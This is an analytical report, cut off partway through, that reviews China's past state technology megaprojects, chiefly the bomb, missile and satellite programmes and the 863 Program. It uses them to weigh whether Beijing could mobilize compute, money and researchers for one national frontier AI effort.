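# China's state technology megaprojects as evidence of whether Beijing could mobilize for one frontier AI effort

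## What mobilization means and what past programmes can show

Since the 1950s, the Chinese state has several times concentrated money, scientists and organizations on a technology its leaders considered essential. The best-known case is Two Bombs, One Satellite, the Mao-era programmes that produced missiles, an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Later cases include the 863 Program, a high-technology research programme that ran from 1986 to 2016, the Tianhe supercomputers, and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which has bought shares in chip firms since 2014. Party leaders treat this ability as a national strength. *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025) quotes a 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping told the country's top scientists and engineers that concentrating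 effort on "big things" was China's greatest advantage.

The claim matters for AI because frontier models, the AI models at or near the best general capability of their time, take resources that few companies can gather alone. The Chinese leadership has so far not chosen to build one through a single national effort. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the central government in 2026 has not settled on one approach to AI and supports several at once. The past programmes are the nearest thing to a test of whether the leadership could coordinate firms, budgets and researchers in such an effort if it chose to.

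### Mobilization capacity and the whole-of-nation system

Mobilization capacity is a state's ability to move money, people and organizations to one goal and keep them there until they reach it. The need to keep them there is easy to overlook. A government can announce and fund a programme within a month and still lose it over the next ten years to a new minister, a budget crisis or a more fashionable technology.

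Political control differs from the capacity to mobilize, though the two often occur together. Cheung lists authoritarian rule and mobilizational capacity as separate attributes of the Chinese system, and the Mao years show why. The leadership could order laboratories and factories to act, but the orders had to pass through a deeply fragmented bureaucracy and economy. Fear of war made the mobilization drives easier to justify. Even then, the strength was mostly in research and development, and factories produced few of the strategic weapons that the scientists had designed.

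The Chinese term for this way of working is *juguo tizhi*, the whole-of-nation system, in which the state concentrates national resources on a chosen task under central direction. Qiushi's *充分发挥新型举国体制优势* (2025), a commentary from the Party's main theoretical journal, defines it as a special arrangement for realizing the will of the state in a particular field. Ye's *新型举国体制彰显中国制度和文化优势* describes it more concretely as the state moving people, money and materials across the country to get a breakthrough in one area. The area need not be scientific, and Ye's examples range from the Korean War to competitive sport.

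Many Chinese readers know the phrase "whole-of-nation system" from sport. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) compares technology policy with the Olympic programme, in which the state runs local competitions and several tiers of selection, hands the daily work to trusted partners and judges the result against foreign rivals. A dispute among Chinese sports scholars produced a sharper definition. *评《建议停止“举国体制”的提法》一文* (Hu and Huang, 2007) calls the system an emergency measure that departs from normal management, and lists urgency, a temporary character and heavy use of resources among its features. By that definition, a permanent whole-of-nation system is close to a contradiction, because a country cannot treat everything as urgent forever.

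The method is not only Chinese. Li and Yu (2023) group the American Manhattan Project and Apollo programme with the Chinese bomb because all of them had a single clear goal, a person or organization plainly responsible for it, and managers who were not constrained by cost. Scholars still disagree about how broadly the term applies. Lei, Qian and Lü (2020), in *The Connotation and Mode of "Whole-Nation System for Science and Technology"*, distinguish a broad sense from a narrow one and describe Soviet, American and Japanese variants.

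China's original whole-of-nation system was part of the planned economy, in which the government allocated resources by administrative command. The practice faded when the country turned to markets in the late 1970s (The Diplomat, 2022). Xi has since promoted a new-type whole-of-nation system, in which the Party sets the goal and firms and markets are meant to do much of the work.

### Who would have to work together

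China's ministries write most of the rules, but political power lies with the Communist Party, which works through commissions above the ministries and committees inside them (Sheehan, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*). The commission that matters most here is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which dates from 2023 and directs national technology policy. Its chair, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group. Most of the commission's membership is secret. It shares responsibility for technology with two other bodies that Cheung describes, a military group for defence technology and a commission for technology with both civilian and military uses.

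Below the commissions sits the State Council, China's cabinet, which issued the national AI plans of 2017 and 2025. Several of the bodies under it have a stake in AI:

- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and has a large say over computing infrastructure.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds major research projects and serves as the Central Science and Technology Commission's office.
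- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial uses and standards.
- The Cyberspace Administration, which also answers to a Party commission of its own, regulates the models.

After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate AI policy across the other agencies. The leadership never announced the arrangement, and Sheehan cannot say how it works or how well. Outsiders therefore cannot confidently name the office that would run a national AI project today.

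State-owned firms control much of the physical infrastructure. China Mobile, the state telephone company, is building gigawatt-scale AI data centre parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Provinces and cities have their own money and ambitions. Their officials win promotion through visible achievements in fields the central government favours, so they bid against each other for AI companies. Many local governments issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of a firm's bill for rented computing, and American Affairs reports single vouchers of up to $1.1 million in Hangzhou. This rivalry spreads technology quickly, but it also gives mayors a reason to keep leading local companies at home, which makes it harder to pool resources in a single national effort.

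State laboratories often mix these interests. For instance, the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba jointly set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017. Private technology firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, also develop many of the country's leading models. Planners in the 1960s had no such firms to deal with. Groenewegen-Lau sees this large private sector as the main difference between the present system and its predecessor.

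### What one frontier AI effort would need

Such an effort would need a very large number of AI chips working together, a few hundred to a few thousand researchers with rare experience, good data, electric power, a great deal of money, and someone with the authority to settle disputes over all of these. Power is probably the easiest for China. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* says the country added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and a big data centre draws between a fraction of a gigawatt and a few gigawatts. Money is harder, though within reach of a large state. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the American AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers already have jobs, many of them at private firms that compete with one another.

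Compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models, is the tightest constraint. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates, from the electric capacity OpenAI disclosed, that the company's data centres came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the firm's own Ascend chips, holds about 81,000 and cost some $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Horinger is only part of China's stock, but adding up all the sites would overstate what a single effort could use, because chips in different places do not readily work as one machine. Many Chinese data centres stood idle or half used after a building boom, and Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus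 data center compute power* identifies the delay in sending data between distant sites and the mismatch between Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware and software as obstacles to linking them.

Pooling resources can still help. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a single national project in the United States could bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. But American companies can buy the chips this would require, while export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy.

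Export controls require sellers to get a government licence, which can be refused, before selling listed goods abroad. The controls that matter here are mainly American and cover advanced chips and the tools for making them. Washington issued a second batch in October 2023 that covered more technologies and countries. Limits on finished chips reduce what Chinese laboratories can buy this year, while limits on tools reduce what Chinese factories will be able to make for years afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more AI computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

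The controls change what mobilization can achieve. A government can redirect engineers and bank loans that are already in the country, but not chips that nobody has made or imported. Scarcity does give the central government a reason to ration. MERICS's *China's AI development model* traces a large state computing scheme partly to the American controls, and warns that the players must coordinate to avoid fragmentation and waste.

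### Four questions for each programme

Asking the same four questions about every programme is more useful than asking whether each one "worked". A satellite that reaches orbit may be a decade late, and a failed company can still leave behind engineers it trained.

1. Could the centre fix one goal and keep it? Choosing means telling most claimants no. Groenewegen-Lau found no public sign that the present leadership has a shortlist, and cites other researchers who counted about 50 priority technologies, far too many for real concentration.
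2. Could it move people and facilities across organizational lines? Laboratories belong to ministries, universities, the army, provinces and companies, and their owners rarely lend out the best staff. The atomic bomb drew on 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities, by the count in Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*. That count says how much coordinating there was to do, and somebody had to do it.
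3. Did the money reach its purpose? Between the announcement and the laboratory bench it passes through funds, local governments and firms. At each stop it can sit unspent, pay for a copy of the next city's plant, or end in a private pocket.
4. Did anyone notice failures and correct them? Officials whose careers depend on success have every reason to keep quiet about trouble. Beijing distrusts local figures enough that it uses sales abroad as a check on whether a favoured firm is any good, as Groenewegen-Lau describes.

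### Why the record is awkward evidence

Chinese public memory of these programmes is selective. A Qiushi commentary credits the whole-of-nation system with the bombs and the satellite, crewed spaceflight and high-speed rail, and describes how 3,000 organizations and nearly 100,000 people took part in the Moon programme. It names no project that failed, so readers cannot use it to estimate the system's success rate. The commentary does concede that foreign control over key technologies has not fundamentally changed, which suggests that the system does not always work.

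Some of the programmes that succeeded had stalled first. Mao called for a Chinese satellite in May 1958, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences drew up plans and formed a team that year, but little came of it. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) reports that the work was properly established only after the physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai at the end of 1964. The nuclear submarine programme stalled too when it was suspended in the early 1960s. Jiang briefly cites the suspension as an example of sound priorities. Perhaps it was, but it also means that the state could not sustain the bomb and submarine programmes at the same time.

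Official histories are written partly to support present-day policy. Jiao and Sun, historians at the Academy, say they want to help the public understand the country's technology strategy, and they conclude that the history proves the policy of self-reliance right. Jiang, a former Party official at a nuclear-industry plant, recommends bringing back the committee that ran the bomb programme. He also maintains that the Chinese bomb cost far less than the American and Soviet ones, but he gives spending figures only for the other two countries. These writers are still worth reading, especially where they admit something inconvenient. Jiao and Sun, for example, set out the case made in 1961 for pausing the weapons work while the economy was close to collapse, and they quote a participant who thought that the people making it had a point.

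It is harder to establish cause, because a product that appears after a state programme begins does not prove that state direction produced it. The bomb builders had Soviet equipment and advisers in their first years. They also knew that a bomb could be built. Liu (2019), in *“两弹一星”工程中的后发优势与劣势分析及启示*, treats this advantage as central, because a latecomer can follow a path that others have proved and avoid some of their risks. More recently, Groenewegen-Lau counts Huawei's 5G mobile technology among the successes of the state megaprojects of 2006–20, but Huawei was a rich company with customers around the world and had strong commercial reasons to develop 5G anyway. Failures are also hard to attribute, since a chip firm that collapses under a state programme might have collapsed without one.

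In 1960 the Chinese state owned the laboratories and factories and could post a physicist to the desert at a day's notice. In 2026 researchers can resign, join a rival or move abroad, and private firms have investors and customers to satisfy, though the state is also far richer. Li and Yu even say that past experience offers few suitable models for the new-type system. The later programmes, in which officials had to work through companies and markets, deserve more weight as evidence of how an AI project would run from day to day. The bomb programme is better evidence of how far the leadership will go when it believes that the country's survival is at stake.

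## The bomb, missile and satellite programmes, 1955–1970

### The decision of 1955

On 15 January 1955 Mao Zedong and the other members of the Party's Secretariat decided to build an atomic industry. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that Mao meant from the outset to use it for weapons. The United States had threatened China with nuclear attack during the Korean War, and the danger returned in 1954, when China began shelling islands held by Taiwan. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, considers this crisis central to Mao's decision. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China needed the bomb if it wanted others to stop bullying it.

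China had few people who could build an atomic bomb. In the *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), two weeks after the decision to build one, the premier estimated that the work would take at least 300 to 500 specialists, more than the country had. When Zhou asked the minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy, the minister said he did not, and Zhou told him to sit in on some classes. Several of the best physicists were working as deans and committee secretaries. The government had long tried and failed to bring one of them from Zhejiang University to Beijing, so Zhou said it would now have to issue an order.

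Many more orders followed, including a Central Committee circular of April 1956, reproduced by Shen and Xia. It assigned the atomic industry just over 10,000 people: 2,462 university graduates, 760 graduates of technical schools, 1,895 officials and technical staff, and 5,055 workers. It told other departments to hand over the officials and workers by July. In November the government created a nuclear ministry, later called the Second Ministry of Machine-building for secrecy.

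Staff for China's nuclear industry arrived before the government had settled its plan. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw military science, complained about the delay in his *Handwritten Letter from Nie Rongzhen to Zhou Enlai* (1957), adding that it was especially unclear what would happen once the plants had made enriched uranium. Soviet engineers were meanwhile carrying out a 1956 agreement that no longer matched what the Chinese wanted, and Nie asked for changes before more money was wasted.

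### What the Soviet Union gave and withheld

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused to help with weapons when he visited Beijing in October 1954 and offered a small research reactor instead. For the next three years Soviet help was nominally peaceful. It included the reactor, a cyclotron for physics experiments, uranium prospecting and places for Chinese physicists at the international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. When Nie asked for help with missiles in 1956, Moscow offered to train 50 students.

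Khrushchev changed his mind about nuclear aid in 1957, after rivals in the Soviet leadership tried to remove him in June and Mao promptly backed him. Shen and Xia believe the aid was repayment for that support. Under an agreement signed on 15 October, Moscow promised equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, help with a test site, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

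Much of this aid arrived. In December 1957, two trains with 60 railway cars brought R-2 missiles and their equipment, and 103 Soviet specialists came to teach soldiers how to use them. The R-2 was an improved copy of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. According to the Nuclear Museum, a delegation led by the weapon designer Evgeny Negin came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how a nuclear bomb works. The museum also describes the Chinese weapons base at Haiyan as a replica of a closed Soviet nuclear city. Russian sources count 640 Soviet specialists in the nuclear programme, while a former vice-minister in Beijing remembered more than 1,000.

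Moscow limited what these people could share. The bomb designers could lecture only on a 1951 design, and each only on the part he had worked on. A missile general had orders to discuss only equipment that China had already received. Moscow also withheld the technology of the diffusion barrier, the porous membrane through which an enrichment plant forces uranium gas to separate out the isotope used in bombs.

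Sino-Soviet relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Jinmen without telling Moscow. Chinese troops then recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, which China kept from Soviet engineers for months and handed over without its heat-seeking sensor. The Soviet teaching model of the bomb sat under guard in sealed railway cars while Soviet officials asked for a special storeroom and then found fault with it. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet Communist Party wrote that it would suspend delivery for the sake of test-ban talks with the West. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking most of the important blueprints with them.

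Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build were complete that September, and another nine shut down entirely for lack of equipment. Even so, Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. Publishers Weekly's review of *China Builds the Bomb*, the 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, instead emphasizes how much the Chinese did without foreign help. The two judgements are compatible, because Soviet engineers laid out most of an industry in five years, and the Chinese then had to finish the plants and design the weapon themselves. In July 1959, Zhou told the nuclear ministry to plan on eight years for this work.

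### The missile academy and the shelved satellite

The missile programme had its own organization, the Fifth Academy of the defence ministry, which opened in October 1956. Its first director was Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, whom the United States had deported the year before on suspicion of communist sympathies. *China's space development history* (Erickson 2014) describes how Qian proposed the programme in February 1956 and how Zhou got him his staff. Nie called in the heads of 33 agencies, and they agreed to give up 30 leading specialists and more than a hundred new graduates. The general who headed the army's engineering institute said the academy could have anyone it named and a few more. By 1961 China's fourteen missile factories employed over 15,000 people.

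The engineers learned by copying the Soviet R-2, and launched a Chinese-built one on 5 November 1960, less than three months after the Soviet advisers left. They then changed the Soviet design to give their next missile, the DF-2, a longer range, without fully understanding how the parts of a rocket affect one another. The DF-2 failed on its first flight in March 1962 because its body vibrated and the engine structure was too weak to withstand the vibration.

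The response to the DF-2 crash is the best evidence that the programme could recognize its mistakes. Nie told the test crews that people learn from failures. Qian flew in to lead the inquiry, and the academy concluded that it had skipped too much ground testing. The central government and the city of Beijing took money from other fields to build test facilities. Qian also brought in a scheduling method from the American Polaris submarine missile programme, which charted every task and its dependencies together. The next DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964, 27 months after the crash, and all eight tests in 1964 and 1965 succeeded. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), written a month after the crash, had described China's missile work as largely copying and behind.

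Mao wanted a satellite, and the planners of Project 581 aimed to launch one before 1 October 1959, the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic. NBR's *Overview of Select Chinese Government Technology and Innovation Programs* records that the project went on hold in January 1959 so that its staff could gain experience with sounding rockets, small research rockets that do not reach orbit. The original date had never been realistic, since China did not launch even a copied short-range missile until late 1960. The satellite was also a low priority. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines of July 1958 that directed people, materials and money to nuclear weapons and put all other projects in second place. Work on the satellite resumed only in 1965, as Project 651.

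### The dispute of 1961–62

The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at crash industrialization, began in 1958 and ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The Soviet engineers left midway through the Leap. Through 1961 and into 1962, senior officials disagreed about whether China should keep building missiles and atomic bombs when it could not feed its people.

The case for a pause was mainly economic. The plants were half finished, the missing equipment was hard to make at home, and the same steel, chemicals and engineers could have helped agriculture and ordinary industry recover. Those who wanted to continue were concerned with war and diplomacy. Erickson quotes Chen Yi, the foreign minister, as saying that China should make its own advanced weapons even if it took the last penny, and that having them would put him in a better position. A 1961 conference at Beidaihe favoured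 continuing, and Mao approved.

The leaders kept the bomb programme going partly by giving up other things. A bomb can use either enriched uranium or plutonium, and China had started production lines for both. According to Jiang, the nuclear ministry put everything into the uranium line and stopped building the plutonium plant, although research on plutonium continued. This was a gamble, since serious trouble at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou would have left the programme with no fuel. It also required choosing between rival claims on resources, which governments usually avoid by giving everybody a little.

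The written orders from that summer were very specific. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961), dated 16 July, called for a narrower range of work and then went through what everyone else had to hand over:

- The Party's personnel department was to find 86 senior scientists and engineers and 92 managers and officials by October.
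- The coal ministry had to give up an experienced team of shaft miners, and the electric power ministry a technical school.
- Planners were to transfer several machine and instrument factories outright, and to name others that would serve the nuclear ministry first.
- The health ministry had to supply about 50 doctors and medical researchers and set aside a Beijing hospital, and the trade unions had to part with a large sanatorium.

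All of the ministry's supplies were to travel as military freight. Such detailed orders suggest that general instructions to support the bomb had not been enough, and that the Central Committee had to name each school and hospital before anyone would give it up.

The staff also ate better than most people. During the famine, the navy and several army regions sent food to the Fifth Academy solely for its scientists and technicians. The 1962 American estimate found good evidence that the 1961 cutbacks had affected the military economy, but allowed that advanced weapons might have been spared. By about 1965, the CIA's *Cost of the Program* described the weapons effort as obviously well insulated during the worst period.

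### The Central Special Committee

By the autumn of 1962 the nuclear ministry had a plan to explode a bomb in 1964, but the plan depended on parts and materials from ministries it did not control. Luo Ruiqing, the vice-premier in charge of the defence industry office, proposed a committee that could give those ministries orders. On 3 November Mao wrote on Luo's report that the idea was very good and that everyone must cooperate vigorously to get the job done. The new committee started work that month, and the Central Committee formally approved it on 14 December.

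Zhou Enlai chaired the committee, whose other fourteen members were seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. They included Nie, Luo and the nuclear minister, Liu Jie. Li Fuchun, Li Xiannian and Bo Yibo, who between them ran state planning, finance and the economic commission, were also members. This membership explains much of the committee's power. A minister who refused to release a factory would normally have appealed to the planners or the finance ministry, but the heads of both sat on the committee.

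The formal decision gave the committee administrative power, so it could issue orders as well as recommendations. Its office, inside Luo's defence industry office, handled the daily work. The nuclear ministry divided the 1964 target into systems and then tasks, and assigned each task to a ministry or institute, which had to name the person responsible, the date and the method. When the nuclear ministry or the army's science commission could not resolve a problem, it referred the problem to the committee, which dealt directly with the ministry or province concerned. In January 1963, the nuclear ministry reported that its uranium mines were behind schedule, and by March the committee had made eight decisions to speed up work on them.

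Jiang sorts the organizations that took part into five groups:

- **Industrial ministries.** The First Ministry of Machine-building alone put nearly 300 factories and more than 30 institutes to work on nuclear equipment. The chemical ministry supplied several hundred products.
- **The Chinese Academy of Sciences.** It assigned more than 20 institutes to the work and gave some others to the nuclear ministry for good.
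- **Universities.** Tsinghua University worked out a chemical process for extracting plutonium, and the army's engineering institute sent over a hundred students to the weapons base in 1963.
- **Military research bodies.** They ran the test site and measured the explosions.
- **Provinces.** Their factories made components, and in a later project Sichuan's machine industry built the equipment for an entire test reactor.

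The official count of 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 other units appears to come from the history of the nuclear industry that Li Jue edited in 1987, though Jiang's notes are slightly out of order, which makes the source hard to confirm. Li had run the weapons base, so he was in a position to know but also had reason to be proud. The count probably treats a factory that made one valve the same as the Lanzhou plant, so it shows how widely the work was spread but is a poor guide to how much each place did.

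The committee could also halt work that was going well. In December 1963 it decided to put a missile warhead ahead of an aircraft bomb, because China's bombers could reach neither Moscow nor Washington. After the Central Committee also put it in charge of missile development in 1965, the committee postponed trial production of the aircraft bomb, even though an aircraft had just dropped one successfully.

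### From the first test to the hydrogen bomb

By January 1964 the Lanzhou plant had enriched enough uranium for a bomb, according to Wikiwand's *Two Bombs, One Satellite*. The committee then had to decide when to test it. On 21 September, in his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964), Zhou reported that the committee had met twice that month and set out three options. China could test between mid-October and early November, which needed at least twenty days of preparation; wait until the following spring and combine the test with an air drop; or delay for strategic reasons until a second set of nuclear bases was further along. Zhou asked for an answer within three days.

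Mao decided whether to carry out the first two nuclear tests, while people closer to the work chose the timing. He chose to go ahead with the first, and the *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), of 11 October, left the commanders at the site to choose a date and hour between 15 and 20 October according to the weather. In a 1965 talk published by the Wilson Center, Zhou recalled that Mao had also decided to go ahead with the second test despite the condemnation it would bring, and had left the date to the committee.

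ThePrint reports that, to keep the test secret, Zhou limited knowledge of its timing to eight people and invented code words for telephone calls, in which the bomb was "Miss Qiu" and the tower was her dressing table. The device exploded on 16 October 1964 on top of the 102-metre tower in the Xinjiang desert. It weighed 1,550 kilograms and worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until a chain reaction starts. American analysts were surprised that it used uranium, because they had not believed that the Lanzhou plant had been running long enough to produce it, and for a time they could not work out where else the material might have come from.

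In May 1965 China tested a nuclear bomb dropped from an aircraft. On 27 October 1966 the army fired a DF-2A missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across western China, over an area where about 10,000 people lived. The engineers had fitted a self-destruct mechanism and a lock to stop the warhead from going off early, but the test still exposed those people to a risk that few governments would have accepted. On 17 June 1967 China tested a hydrogen bomb.

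### What it cost

Lewis and Xue estimate that the nuclear programme cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or roughly $4.1 billion, from 1955 to 1964. That is slightly more than China's entire defence budget for 1957 and 1958 combined. Spread over ten years, it averages about a fifth of one of those annual budgets each year. The state has never published full accounts, and the estimate excludes most of the missile work and the later tests in Two Bombs, One Satellite.

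The CIA considered the loss of skilled people and good materials to weapons work more serious than the money spent. It estimated all Chinese military spending in about 1965 at around 10 percent of national output, somewhat more than in Britain or France. Weapons work took chemists and design engineers who could have been building fertilizer plants, in a country that had just been through a famine. Two of China's largest steel mills had been crippled for five years because nobody could design the rolling equipment that the Soviet Union had stopped supplying. The best scientists had also left teaching, and the CIA's analysts thought it conceivable that China would end up with fewer highly trained researchers than if it had developed the weapons more slowly.

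These analysts worked from outside and had to guess at a good deal, but Zhou agreed with them on the main point. In November 1964, a month after the first test, he told foreign visitors that the nuclear programme had placed an enormous burden on the economy.

### The scientists, and what the Cultural Revolution did to them

Much of the scientific leadership had trained abroad. The CIA counted the physicists, chemists and metallurgists known to have returned to China by mid-1965 and compared them with the number that a nuclear programme of this size would need:

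| Field | Returned from abroad | Needed for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 147 | 150 |
| Chemists | 313 | 325 |
| Metallurgists | 90 | 125 |

About three-quarters of those who had returned from abroad held doctorates, and 60 percent had studied in the West. The supply was so thin that a programme like this could have absorbed almost all of the country's foreign-trained experts in these fields, though they did not necessarily all work on the bomb. Most of the rest of the staff were young graduates. The physicist Wang Ganchang had worked at Dubna until 1960, and Yang Jiachi, a specialist in automatic control, came back from abroad to work on rockets. Both men later signed the letter to Deng Xiaoping that led to the 863 Program.

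Their foreign education made these people politically suspect, and Nie worked hard to shield them. He had intellectuals in the space programme classified as "workers", a safer category. He also ruled that the Fifth Academy's staff should spend five-sixths of their working hours on research, which shows how much time political meetings and manual labour had been taking. In 1961 he stopped officials from expelling recruits on political grounds and called back experts they had sent to the countryside.

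This protection broke down after 1966, when Mao launched the Cultural Revolution against supposed enemies in the Party and among the educated. Rival factions formed inside the missile ministry, the successor to the Fifth Academy. On 8 June 1968 members of one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, the metallurgist who ran the ministry's materials institute. In the late 1950s Zhou had named Yao as one of the returned specialists the state had placed in leading posts. After the killing Zhou had officials draw up a list of scientists for special protection. Zhao Jiuzhang, whose letter to Zhou had revived the satellite project, killed himself that October after a long period of public denunciation. In 1999 the state awarded both men posthumous medals for their part in Two Bombs, One Satellite.

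The Cultural Revolution also disrupted the work. The satellite needed a rocket based on a new, longer-range missile, the DF-4, and Erickson reports that development of the missile at first came almost to a standstill. Zhou questioned the engineers in detail before the missile's first flight in November 1969, but the second stage failed to ignite. The satellite nevertheless reached orbit in April 1970, eighteen months after Zhao's death. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *China's space development activities for becoming a "Space Science Superpower"* (2026) counts China as the fifth country to launch a satellite on its own. The satellite weighed more than the other four countries' first satellites combined, and was best known for broadcasting the song "The East Is Red".

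### Conditions that helped

The designers knew that their goal was possible. Shortly before the 1964 test, Khrushchev told a Japanese politician that the Chinese would be able to explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had given them much of the technology and taught them how. By Jiang's figures, China took two years and eight months to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while Britain took four years and seven months and France eight and a half years. Britain and France also knew that a hydrogen bomb could work, so this knowledge cannot fully explain why China was faster. The Chinese leadership's willingness to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else probably accounts for part of the difference.

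The programme also benefited from having the state as its only customer. A nuclear test has a clear result, and the army was glad to have a missile that the Soviet Union would have considered outdated. The weapons did not have to be cheap or compete with foreign products. The programme did less well when it had to produce in quantity or match the best in the world. China deployed only about 90 DF-2 missiles during the 1970s. The National Security Archive notes that American intelligence expected China to have an intercontinental missile in service by 1971, but the army did not deploy the DF-5, which could reach the United States, until 1981.

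Staff had little choice about where they worked. According to Jiang, people the Party transferred to the desert did not ask for overtime pay or hardship allowances. His account is nostalgic, and institutions did resist, as Zhou's trouble with the physicist in Zhejiang shows. Even so, no other employer could draw staff away from the weapons base by offering higher pay.

The programme's patrons may have mattered most. China's aircraft industry was part of the same planned economy, could draw on the same kind of assigned labour, and also had a single customer. But the leadership ranked aircraft below missiles, and Erickson finds that the industry had no protectors comparable to Zhou and Nie. It suffered badly from the political infighting that the missile programme mostly survived.

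## The 863 Program and the 2006 megaprojects, 1986–2016

### The letter of March 1986

In 1986, sixteen years after China launched its first satellite, four veterans of its weapons and space programmes asked the leadership to back high technology again. According to Kankan News, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun visited Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, one night that February, and the two talked until morning. They brought in the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the space engineer Yang Jiachi, and on 3 March the four sent a letter to Deng Xiaoping, then China's top leader. The United States had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme, and Europe and Japan had new technology programmes too. The scientists proposed that China track these developments with whatever money and people it could spare. They argued that waiting ten or fifteen years, until the country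 was richer, would be too late, and that China could not simply import the newest technology.

Deng wrote two days later that the matter needed a quick decision, but working out the details took most of the year. The State Council held seven meetings. Du (2019), who later led the programme's laser experts, recalls in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* that more than 200 scientists debated the plan for over half a year, settled on limited goals and put civilian uses ahead of military ones. On 18 November 1986 the government issued the outline of the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter.

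The 863 planners had to narrow the gap with foreign laboratories in seven fields at once: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. They divided these into 15 topics and added marine technology in 1996. Such a programme can produce much useful work, but no single event can show that it has succeeded, as an explosion could for the bomb programme.

### Expert panels and competitive grants

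The state chose the fields, and scientists made most of the technical decisions within them. Panels of researchers from different institutions ran each field or topic, while government offices set the strategy and provided support. Du links this design to a 1985 decision on science reform that was meant to introduce competition. Institutes had to apply for 863 money and were free not to, whereas the bomb programme had relied on orders.

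The arrangement is clearest for 2001–05. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes two levels of experts, with committees supervising and advising on whole fields and panels below them making the technical decisions on particular subjects. Ma (2006), *马颂德副部长在“十五”863计划总结汇报会上的讲话*, a speech by the vice-minister responsible, explains how the money reached the laboratories. On the civilian side, panels for 19 subjects published guidelines, took applications from anyone and sent them to other specialists for review. The civilian side also had 27 key projects, which aimed at complete products or systems such as electric cars and a submersible for depths of 7,000 metres. For these, a general expert panel and the future user divided the work into parts and put them out to tender.

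The programme made more than 6,000 grants in those five years, averaging 2.3 million yuan, or less than $300,000 at the time. Universities won the most grants, but companies received 40 percent of the money. About 100,000 researchers took part, as many as a very large mobilization would involve, but they worked on thousands of separate tasks, and most stayed with their usual employers.

The military ran part of the 863 Program. *China's Program for Science and Technology Modernization* (Springut, Schlaikjer and Chen, 2011), a study for a US congressional commission, reports that the science ministry and its predecessor ran most fields, while the defence science commission ran space and lasers. Under the programme's later management measures, *国家高技术研究发展计划（863计划）管理办法*, the ministry took the lead and divided the work with the army's General Armaments Department. Much of the information technology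 research had both civilian and military uses, so the division was less clear in practice than in the rules.

Political scientists tend to describe Chinese bureaucracy either as a chain of command under the Party or as a set of agencies that bargain with each other. Zhi and Pearson (2017), in *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy*, traced how the 863 Program made decisions over thirty years. They find merit in both descriptions but argue that both miss important parts of how officials behave, and the "adaptive" in their title points to change over time. Ma's speech supports this point. In 2001 the ministry separated exploratory research from product-building, and in 2006 it abolished the subject panels and drew on a pool of tens of thousands of reviewers instead. These changes show that officials were willing to revise the rules, but it is harder to establish whether the new rules produced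 better research.

### What the programme cost

Published figures for the early budget differ widely. Several Chinese accounts say that Deng and the central leadership approved 10 billion yuan, equal to about a twentieth of all state spending in 1986. Wang Ganchang, after a long silence, had dared to suggest only 200 million a year, and the contrast makes the story attractive. Xinmin Weekly (2019) describes the 10 billion as a special fund and says that the leadership expected the tasks to take about 15 years, though readers can easily mistake the sum for a single year's budget. The encyclopedia entry *Program 863* gives around 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans.

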